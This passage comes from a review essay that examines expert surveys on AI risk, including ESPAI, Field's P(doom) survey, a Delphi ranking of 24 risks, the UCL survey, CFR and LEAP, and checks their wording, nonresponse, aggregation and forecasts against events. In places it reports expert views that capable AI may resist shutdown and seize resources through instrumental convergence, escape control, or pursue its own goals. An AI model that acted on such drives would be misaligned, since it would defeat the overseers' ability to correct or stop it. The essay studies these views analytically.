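Grace defends the AI Impacts design, writing that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. In their paper, she and her colleagues say they wrote several versions of the extinction question partly to find out how much the wording matters, and that the answers were "mostly consistent". They also found little sign that activists dominated the sample, since only about 10 per cent of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

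Dietterich is right about the five-outcome question, which requires people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. A researcher who doubts this can only answer hypothetically, and newspapers that leave out the assumption present a conditional estimate as a prediction. But the general extinction question does not require this assumption, and anyone who thinks there is no danger can enter zero. The five-outcome question also offers "extremely good" on equal terms with "extremely bad".

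His objection is stronger if he means that the question itself suggests an answer. A person who had never considered extinction may feel that a survey would only ask about it if it were a real possibility, and enter 5 per cent instead of 0.001 per cent. Grace and colleagues can't rule this out by comparing their own versions of the question, because every version mentions extinction. They report that in another study, college graduates' answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on whether the question included examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway, but this has not been tested in ESPAI.

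The UCL team instead asked its respondents an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from the replies that existential risk is not what concerns most researchers. The question's main advantage is that it doesn't suggest an answer, but it measures what comes to mind first, not how likely anything is. A researcher who puts extinction at 5 per cent and a flood of false information at 95 per cent could sensibly name false information. The two surveys are therefore compatible. Most researchers worry more about other things, but many of them still give extinction a probability that they would find unacceptable for a plane crash.

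ESPAI suggests the same divided attitude. In 2023, 55 per cent of the 671 respondents asked this question thought that other people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Researchers can believe this and still see a substantial risk if they think the public fears the wrong things.

### Why experts disagree

Experts differ widely on the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, which the field informally calls "P(doom)". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, who considers it practically zero. To find out why experts disagree, Field surveyed 111 people, of whom 66 per cent were academic researchers, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent worked on AI safety. They rated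 how well they knew certain technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements that Field had drawn from earlier interviews with AI experts.

The answers formed two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. They also want general AI sooner. The other group sees advanced AI as an agent that may escape control. They expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they prefer to wait for general AI.

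The clusters disagree over instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to share subgoals such as avoiding shutdown and gathering resources. Russell and colleagues used this argument in their 2015 agenda. If it applies to real systems, an off switch would not be a reliable remedy, because a capable system would have a reason to keep people from using it. The argument does not apply if future AI is a tool without goals.

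Only 21 per cent of Field's respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's summary gives 21 per cent as the share who "had heard of" it, which understates how many recognised the term.) Respondents who knew the term tended to be more concerned. Of these, 29 per cent thought that future AI would be a tool without goals, compared with 41 per cent of the others. The gap was wider for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems when people can't check everything the systems do. Among those who knew that term, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of those who did not.

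Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated is −0.23, which means the two answers share only about 5 per cent of their variation. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety. The ten or so safety researchers in the sample could alone produce much of the pattern, because they know the vocabulary and are very worried. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship programme through which Field ran the study.

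In a small experiment, Field also had each respondent read one of four short texts, including an argument about alignment by Stuart Russell, a dramatic scenario of the near future, and an ordinary news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences between the texts could have been due to chance. The result does not support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the argument, though five minutes of reading is a weak test of whether education changes minds.

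Another source of disagreement about the danger is whether existing machine-learning methods can produce general AI. Asked to rate the claim that they can from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. Someone who doubts this claim has little reason to fear such systems soon, whatever they think of instrumental convergence.

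The speed of AI progress also matters, because mistakes are easier to correct when progress is gradual. In 2023 the median ESPAI respondent gave about even odds to the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. But the median respondent gave only a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions two years after high-level machine intelligence, and a 60 per cent chance after thirty years. The 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were still divided over whether AI can improve itself in this way, and how soon.

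The clusters overlap more than their names suggest. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These shares total 120 per cent, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They presumably think the risk is real but smaller than people generally claim.

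Discussion has done little to narrow the gap. In one experiment, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. The concerned side, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither side moved substantially towards the other. The participants then looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about 1 percentage point out of 20.

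## Which risks do experts put first?

Experts' estimates of the probability of extinction do not show how they rank it against fraud, unemployment or war. Several studies compare such risks directly, and their results look contradictory. Specialists in AI risk put dangerous capabilities and weapons near the top, while foreign policy experts chose lost jobs and weakened democracy. AI researchers seldom named extinction as their single greatest worry.

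### A ranking of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed ranking. It reports a three-round Delphi study conducted between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Some were invited and others volunteered, which probably attracted people who were already concerned. Only nine said they worked for a leading AI company.

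The 24 risks come from a catalogue that sorts 1,725 entries from 74 earlier lists. They range from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so 163 rated lack of transparency and 34 rated environmental harm.

For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here:

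| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under 10,000 dollars | Slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | 10,000 to 1 million dollars | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | 1 to 100 million dollars | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | 100 million to 10 billion dollars | Authoritarian takeover |
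| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | 100 billion dollars or more | Global collapse of democracy |

A risk's mean severity is the average level, weighted by the probability of each:

severity = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

Participants did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The five risks with the highest severity under business as usual were:

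| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or a system with the wrong goals. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems. "False information" covers only falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently, because deliberate disinformation has its own entry.

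The order within the top five means little, because only 0.05 points separate the highest severity from the lowest and the intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlap. Severity also doesn't show how experts spread their probabilities across the five levels. Suppose one expert gives 55 per cent to level 3, 40 to level 4 and 5 to level 5, while another gives 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent to the five levels in order. Both give a severity of 3.5, but the second expert thinks a catastrophe is six times as likely. False information can therefore almost match weapons on severity with a much lower chance of catastrophe.

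The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe by late 2030 under business as usual. With mitigations, five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. All 24 stayed at 5 per cent or more. The estimate for AI systems pursuing their own goals, the risk closest to loss of control, fell from about 17 to 9 per cent.

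The largest falls were in risks that started high, perhaps because experts think those risks are easier to reduce, or because they had further to fall. Saeri and colleagues cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also described the mitigations only briefly, so one participant may have imagined voluntary testing and another strict regulation.

It would be a mistake to combine the 18 probabilities as if the risks were independent. Eighteen separate risks of exactly 10 per cent would give

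1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

or an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. But the categories overlap. If terrorists used an AI system to help make a virus, the attack would fit both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Nobody asked the panel how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would happen.

### How 100 billion dollars becomes a catastrophe

A risk reaches the top level of the scale if it kills more than a million people or costs at least 100 billion dollars. If the two thresholds were equally bad, each death would count for 100,000 dollars:

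100 billion dollars / 1 million deaths = 100,000 dollars per death

Saeri and colleagues did not intend this as an exchange rate, and they acknowledge that harms at the same level may not be equally bad. For example, they suggest permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

Unemployment shows how the financial threshold can lift a risk up the list. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers who each earned 100,000 dollars were out of work for a year, the lost pay alone would count as catastrophic:

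1 million × 100,000 dollars = 100 billion dollars

The participant added that this could happen in a future that was good for society overall. The scale counts losses without subtracting gains, so a technology that cost workers 100 billion dollars and earned other people 500 billion would still reach the top level.

Small losses can also add up to a catastrophe. In their comments, some participants treated losses of 20 billion dollars a year from scams or cyberattacks as catastrophic, presumably because they would total 100 billion over five years. Under this reading, many ordinary thefts can score as highly as a pandemic, while someone who thought only of sudden disasters would give fraud a much lower probability. One participant wrote that cyberattacks already did more than enough damage each year, and an answer on that basis describes present damage more than it predicts future damage.

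The threshold was 10 billion dollars in a pilot test with six experts. Saeri and colleagues raised it because some risks already caused more damage than that every year. They kept the upper limit of "severe" at 10 billion, so the scale has no category for a loss of 50 billion dollars.

Each participant gave one set of probabilities for all ten kinds of harm together. The results therefore can't separate financial losses from deaths in the 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks or the 11 per cent for inequality and unemployment. The financial threshold probably raises both figures, since a cyberattack can do 100 billion dollars of damage without killing anyone.

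The Delphi study's headline result is less alarming than it sounds. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, and they cite American dam safety guidelines. But a standard for protecting people from a dam failure does not transfer easily to a category that also includes lost wages. LEAP defines "catastrophe" much more strictly, as an event that kills a tenth of humanity, which is about 800 times as many deaths as the Delphi threshold. The median LEAP expert gave only a 1 per cent chance of an AI-related event on that scale by 2030, even with rapid AI progress.

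### Who is exposed and who should act

The Delphi panel also rated seven groups from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable they were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. People who use AI and people affected by it without using it had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Companies that supply computing power and data had a median of 2 for most risks. Among 14 economic sectors, the experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable.

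The panel rated the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers at 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and gave similarly high ratings to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The affected public mostly received 2 or 3. One expert argued that the public lacks the power to reduce these risks, and that holding it responsible would shift blame away from those who can.

Saeri and colleagues interpret this gap as a problem of incentives. A developer that holds back a dangerous capability loses business to competitors, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Airline passengers also depend on engineers for their safety, but binding standards and liability give engineers strong reasons to be careful. Saeri and colleagues argue that AI needs similar arrangements. This is their interpretation, not a survey result, because they did not ask the panel which measures would work or what they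 would cost.

Participants also had to give a single responsibility rating that covered who ought to act, who is able to act and who contributes to the harm. A regulator, for example, may have a strong duty to act but contribute little to the harm. One participant rated governance bodies as only "minimally responsible" for fraud, reasoning that a judge is not responsible for the crimes that come before the court. Another thought users should be more responsible than developers for biased results, and compared general-purpose AI to a knife, which is useless if its maker has to keep it blunt.

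The experts agreed most about the extremes. They reached consensus on 81 per cent of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14 per cent of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. The gap is partly due to the definition of consensus, which required more than 60 per cent of participants to choose the median answer. If the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half of them must have chosen it, which is already close to that threshold.

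### One worry at a time

The UCL survey asked far more people a much simpler question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*) emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI papers in June and July 2024. About 5.3 per cent completed the survey, and 3,718 people wrote an answer to this question. In the final sample, 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations.

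The researchers read the answers and sorted them into about 50 categories by hand. The most common were:

- malicious use, 10.6 per cent
- misuse, 9.9 per cent
- misinformation, 8.8 per cent
- the impact on jobs, 7.1 per cent

Existential risk came to 3.4 per cent, behind public misunderstanding of AI (5.4 per cent) and hype (5.1 per cent). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology and worry about how people use it. They regard the result as a correction to the attention that the media and policymakers give to long-term risks.

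The ranking depends partly on how the researchers drew their categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent), "advanced AI" (2.0), unspecified "safety" (1.6) and "disempowerment" (1.0) separately from existential risk. Together with existential risk, these make

3.4 + 4.0 + 2.0 + 1.6 + 1.0 = 12.0

which is more than any single category. The true share is probably lower, because an answer could belong to as many as three categories and some of these answers were not about disaster. But anyone who merges these categories should also merge the different kinds of misuse, and nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Misuse therefore still comes first, although extinction and loss of control look less marginal than the 3 per cent suggests.

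The categories for misuse are also vague. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, wrote for Responsible AI UK that few respondents described a specific case or made clear who would do the harm. "Misuse" was meant for incorrect or inappropriate use, but the published example, a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", sounds malicious. A researcher who feared that terrorists would kill billions of people with an engineered pandemic could have written only "bad actors", which would count as malicious use.

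### Other ways of asking

ESPAI's 2023 respondents rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved. Grace and colleagues report that more than half chose "substantial" or "extreme" for several of them, including the spread of misinformation, stronger authoritarian control and worse inequality. Unlike the UCL question, this format did not force respondents to choose between risks, and they could rate all 11 scenarios "extreme". The ratings therefore show which dangers researchers take seriously but are a weak guide to which they would deal with first.

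For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Their most common reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that it makes other risks worse. If AI systems speed up AI research, dangerous abilities of every kind arrive sooner. In 17 interviews, researchers feared that institutions and human understanding would not keep up.

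These interviews are strong evidence of how people close to the subject think, but weak evidence of how AI researchers in general would rank automated AI research as a risk. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found many of them through papers or workshops on self-improving AI. The interviewer discussed the subject at length before asking how it compared with other risks. Participants in the Delphi study couldn't rank automated AI research because it is not one of the 24 risks listed, and the ability to develop AI appears only as one example of a dangerous capability. If researchers are right that automated AI research multiplies other risks, it doesn't fit well into such a list, because its harm would show up under weapons, cyberattacks and the other entries.

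The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy organisation, surveyed its members and partner institutes between April and June 2026. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses, 237 of them complete. Only 5 per cent of respondents thought that domestic institutions would keep pace with AI. The "top concerns" were job displacement, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture, in which AI companies gain influence over their regulators.

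The phrase "top concerns" overstates the finding. CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked respondents where slow-moving institutions were most likely to cause social or political instability. They could choose from four answers or write their own. Three of the four became the top concerns, and the fourth was courts that cannot deal with harm from AI. Extinction was not on the list and would have been an odd answer to that question.

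CFR's summary of the results has a similar problem. Respondents rated seven possible events separately, judging how each would affect international rules on AI if it happened. More than 70 per cent thought a serious AI accident would make the rules more coherent, and about as many said the same of a binding treaty. The summary, however, describes an accident as the "most likely trigger for change" in the view of more than 70 per cent of respondents.

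### Why the lists differ

| Study | Who answered | What they judged | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 specialists in AI risk, 2025 | Severity of 24 risks over five years | Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weapons share first place |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 3,718 AI researchers, 2024 | Their greatest worry, in their own words | Malicious use, misuse and misinformation lead |
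| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers, 2023 | Concern that 11 scenarios deserve | Over half are seriously concerned about misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality |
| Field and colleagues | 25 researchers, 2025 | Automated AI research compared with other risks | 20 place it among the gravest |
| Brandt and Segal | 362 foreign policy experts, 2026 | Sources of instability by 2035, from a short list | Job losses, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture lead |

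These studies differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. The Delphi study allows a cleaner comparison because its participants also chose up to three risks that concerned them most over the same five years. Of these participants, 26.8 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5 per cent chose power centralisation and 22.1 per cent chose deliberate disinformation. If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each would have had 12.5 per cent. Competitive dynamics, which shared first place on severity, was not among the top five concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but 20th on severity.

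The ranking changed even though the panel, risks and period were the same, partly because everyone chose from the full list of concerns, while only people with relevant knowledge rated severity. Participants may also worry about harms that a scale of deaths and dollars measures badly, such as people gradually losing the habit of thinking for themselves.

Researchers in the UCL survey gave different answers when they were offered a list. Asked to tick the ways AI could harm people's lives, they most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. In the open question, only 4.0 per cent mentioned privacy, 1.2 per cent security and 0.9 per cent fraud. People readily tick a problem they would not have thought of first. The list came from a survey of the British public, so it reflects what its designers expected ordinary people to worry about.

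Misinformation came first in the closed question and third in the open one. It was also one of the scenarios that seriously concerned over half of ESPAI's respondents. In the Delphi study, accidental falsehoods ranked fifth for severity, and deliberate disinformation ranked third among the concerns. Misinformation's high ranking therefore depends less on the method than most other risks' rankings do.

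The UCL survey's 3 per cent is compatible with ESPAI's extinction figures, because the UCL survey asked researchers what worried them most, while ESPAI asked how likely they thought extinction was. A researcher might see a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction within 75 years, and be almost certain that AI-made falsehoods will damage elections within five. She would be among the 38 to 51 per cent in ESPAI who give an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 10 per cent chance, but she would write "misinformation" in the UCL survey.

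The time horizon makes the contrast sharper. If she spreads her 10 per cent evenly over the 75 years, the part that falls within the next five is

10% × 5 / 75 ≈ 0.7%

In a five-year survey like the Delphi study, extinction looks very unlikely beside misinformation. But ranking the risks by expected deaths puts extinction first by a wide margin, because even a 0.7 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to more than 50 million expected deaths. Either order is defensible, and a government protecting next year's election would have good reason to use a different one from a government deciding whether to allow a new kind of AI system.

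Experts' priorities also vary with their profession and prior beliefs. In the UCL survey, 51 per cent of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. About 5 per cent of those who agreed worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2 per cent of those who agreed and 10 per cent of those who did not. In the interviews, researchers at leading AI companies said that their managers encouraged them to discuss self-improving AI, while one participant said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants also disagreed about which group's view is more reliable. Some at the companies thought that academics had not seen how fast systems were improving, while more sceptical participants said that companies have investors to impress.

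## How far can the survey numbers be trusted?

Researchers at companies and universities disagree partly because they see different evidence. Some of the spread in the survey results also comes from how the questions are worded, who answers them, and how the organisers combine and report the answers. Some of the forecasts are now old enough to compare with events.

### Wording

ESPAI's 2023 dates for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour, 2047 and 2116, should nearly coincide. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet respondents put it 69 years later. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022, so it is not the result of one unusual sample.

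Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Only the question about machine intelligence included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before estimating a date for full automation, respondents had to estimate when four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated and name a job that would be among the last to go. Some may also have pictured machines replacing workers, although the question was only about what was feasible. None of these explanations settles which date is better. The better estimate is 2116 if thinking about real jobs corrects a careless first answer, but 2047 if it fixes people's attention on the hardest job.

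The answer format also affects the forecasts. Respondents who named years expected even odds of high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed periods expected them in 34. AI Impacts gives both formats equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. Adamczewski (2024) lists the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The median respondent saw an even chance within 20 years when asked for a year, but a 30 per cent chance when asked about the next 20 years.

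These differences are larger than the changes between surveys that make headlines. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, about a fifth of the gap between the two questions. But the change is more trustworthy than either date, because the wording stayed the same, so a constant bias largely cancels out. AI Impacts invited authors from more conferences in 2023, but those from the original two conferences held very similar views to the rest.

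Small probabilities may be even more sensitive to wording. In the experiment where college graduates' estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of almost a million, those who gave the tiny numbers had first read examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that the 5 per cent in ESPAI comes from people who believe a much smaller number. She argues that someone who believes 0.0001 per cent and wants to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. This is a good reply to the idea that people round up, but a weaker one to the possibility that many people have no settled number and make one up to suit the format.

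### The people who did not answer

Only 15 per cent of the researchers whom ESPAI reached in 2023 took part. With 40 per cent as a round figure for those who saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, the share among everyone invited is

0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × x

where x is the unknown share among those who did not answer. If x is 0, the result is 6 per cent. If x is 1, it is 91 per cent. The survey's size does not narrow this range, because a large sample reduces only the errors due to chance.

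Both extremes require very strange behaviour. For the true share to be 6 per cent, every worried researcher must have answered, along with fewer than one in ten of the others. Suppose instead that worried researchers were twice as likely to answer as the rest. The true share p then satisfies

2p / (2p + (1 − p)) = 0.40

which gives p = 0.25. If they were half as likely to answer, p would be about 0.57. Even a strong bias would therefore leave a large minority, or a small majority, who see a risk of at least 10 per cent.

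Nobody has measured the bias directly, but there is some evidence about its size. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who answered and 589 who did not. Researchers in industry answered at 61 per cent of the average rate, women at 66 per cent, people with at least 1,000 citations at 69 per cent and people in Asia at 84 per cent. Most of these gaps matter little for the risk figures. Respondents in industry and academia gave the same median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment. Women expected less extreme outcomes, but they make up only about a tenth of both samples. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10 per cent rather than 5, so a more representative sample might have given a slightly higher median.

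These comparisons cover careers and backgrounds but not opinions. A researcher who finds talk of extinction silly may have the same job, country and citation count as a worried colleague, and still delete the invitation. But the invitation did not mention risk, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have left over the extinction questions. According to Grace, about 15 per cent of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction.

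Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Concern about AI is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey, yet their median probability for extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5 per cent.

One table in the 2023 paper seems to show a much stronger link between interest and worry. In it, 34 per cent of people who had thought little about the subject put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 per cent, compared with 71 per cent of those who had thought a lot about it. The 71 cannot be right, because another table gives the second group's median answer as 5 per cent. It was probably switched with the 41 listed for extremely good outcomes, since switching them back makes the tables agree. The shares would then be 34 and 41 per cent, and having too many interested people in the sample would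 not distort the result much.

People who object to the survey are the hardest to study. In 2024 AI Impacts gave invitees a link for explaining why they declined. Only 12 people used it, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Grace suggests paying some invitees much more than 50 dollars and estimating the effect, which would be a better test than further demographic checks. The UCL survey has a bigger problem, because only about 5 per cent of invitees completed it. Depending on how the rest would have answered, the share of researchers whose greatest worry is existential risk could be anywhere from 0.2 to 95 per cent.

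### Combining the answers

AI Impacts averages the respondents' probabilities for each year. Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data uses the median instead. Suppose three people give a milestone a 5, 10 and 90 per cent chance by 2050, and a 40, 95 and 99 per cent chance by 2100. The means are 35 and 78 per cent, while the medians are 10 and 95. The median starts below the mean and later overtakes it, because the outlying answers (90 for 2050 and 40 for 2100) pull the mean towards them but not the median. Adamczewski found this pattern for both general milestones and for all four jobs.

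He also pools the questions about tasks and occupations, giving them equal weight. The table shows the years by which each method reaches a given probability.

| Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, high-level machine intelligence | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Mean, full automation of labour | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Median, both questions pooled | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The year 2843 comes from a minority who think full automation is many centuries away or impossible. Their answers keep the mean probability below 80 per cent long after most respondents are nearly certain it will have happened.

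Neither method is clearly right. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it because it gives the same result whether one combines years or probabilities. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to extreme forecasts. For forecasts of 0.1 and 10 per cent, it gives about 1 per cent, while the ordinary average is about 5. But it fails on this data because a single answer of 0 or 100 per cent decides the result.

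A less important criticism is that the curve AI Impacts fits to each person's three answers often misses one of them, because it has only two adjustable parameters. One respondent gave a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent. But replacing the curves barely changed the combined forecast.

Pooling the two dates into a single figure would prevent articles from reporting only one of them. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported at least one of the dates. Six gave only the earlier date, for high-level machine intelligence, and one gave both. But the pooled date, 2073, is a compromise between two answers that ought to agree, and readers can't tell from it which answer respondents would keep if they saw both questions side by side.

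His most useful addition is the range of opinion. A quarter of respondents put the chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048 below 1 per cent, and another quarter put it above 60 per cent. Because no single date conveys that range, he recommends quoting two points, a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103.

### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

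Organisers can also introduce errors when they describe their results. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, stated that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid AI progress by 2030, although the panel had not given a probability for it. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer.

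Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem, and a pseudonymous writer pursued it with the institute. As titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, sets out, the institute had confused three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress? The main text presented the results as answers to this.
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice in 2030? A footnote described this question.
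- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? The survey actually asked this.

The answers can differ a lot. Adapting titotal's example, take a member who sees a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. She expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 per cent to choose it even if it does not. The share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

Her best answer is 36 because LEAP scores forecasts by their squared error, which rewards the weighted average. If it scored them by absolute error, her best answer would be 20, the share in the more likely case. Few respondents can have worked this out, since the question and its scenarios fill three and a half pages. One superforecaster, David Mathers, later admitted misreading the question.

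The institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. This describes the question accurately, but it remains unclear which question each person thought they were answering. The institute had a good reason to ask about votes, because it can count them in 2030 and score the forecasts, whereas people may still disagree about whether progress was "rapid". Titotal accepts this and suggests also asking for a direct probability. The mistake affects only one of the report's 18 questions, though it is one of the few about AI progress as a whole.

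Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even the slowest includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, and people who expected less progress still had to pick one of the three. Describing that much progress as "slow" may have raised respondents' idea of what is normal.

### Forecasts checked against events

The worst known miss concerns mathematics. ESPAI asks when AI will be able to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, without further human input. The combined answer in 2023 was 27 years, or about 2050. In the 2024 edition the median was slightly later, at about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. The result has not yet been formally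 validated, which could take several years. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The condition about human input leaves some room to dispute whether the forecast event has happened, but not enough to explain a 28-year gap.

The 2023 respondents had also expected AI to take 22 years to routinely prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. They most often named computer and mathematical jobs as among the last to be automated.

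A median of 2054 doesn't mean that respondents thought success in 2026 was impossible. Someone can give an event a 5 per cent chance by 2026 and an even chance by 2054, and unlikely things do happen. One early result is therefore weak evidence of bad forecasting. A series of misses in the same direction is much stronger evidence, and Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, collects several:

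| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: 90 billion dollars by the end of 2026 | 100 billion dollars by July 2026 |

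Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than those of most panel members, so the typical member did worse than Todd. FrontierMath results had already surprised forecasters in a separate survey. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, OpenAI's o3 model scored 24 per cent at the end of 2024, which made that survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 out of date a year early.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether that would last, so he often made a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points rather than ratios. On a test where scores keep doubling, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent in one period suggests a rise from 10 to 20 per cent in another, not from 10 to 12.

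Todd thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, because things they expected within six months took six to 18. He chose which forecasts to discuss, and in 2025 he had argued that general AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so his list may favour fast progress. But he includes his own failures and some results that point the other way. His revenue forecast of 225 billion dollars for the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters also misjudged what AI could do more than how quickly the economy would respond, and were right to expect no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

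### How the LEAP panel changed its mind

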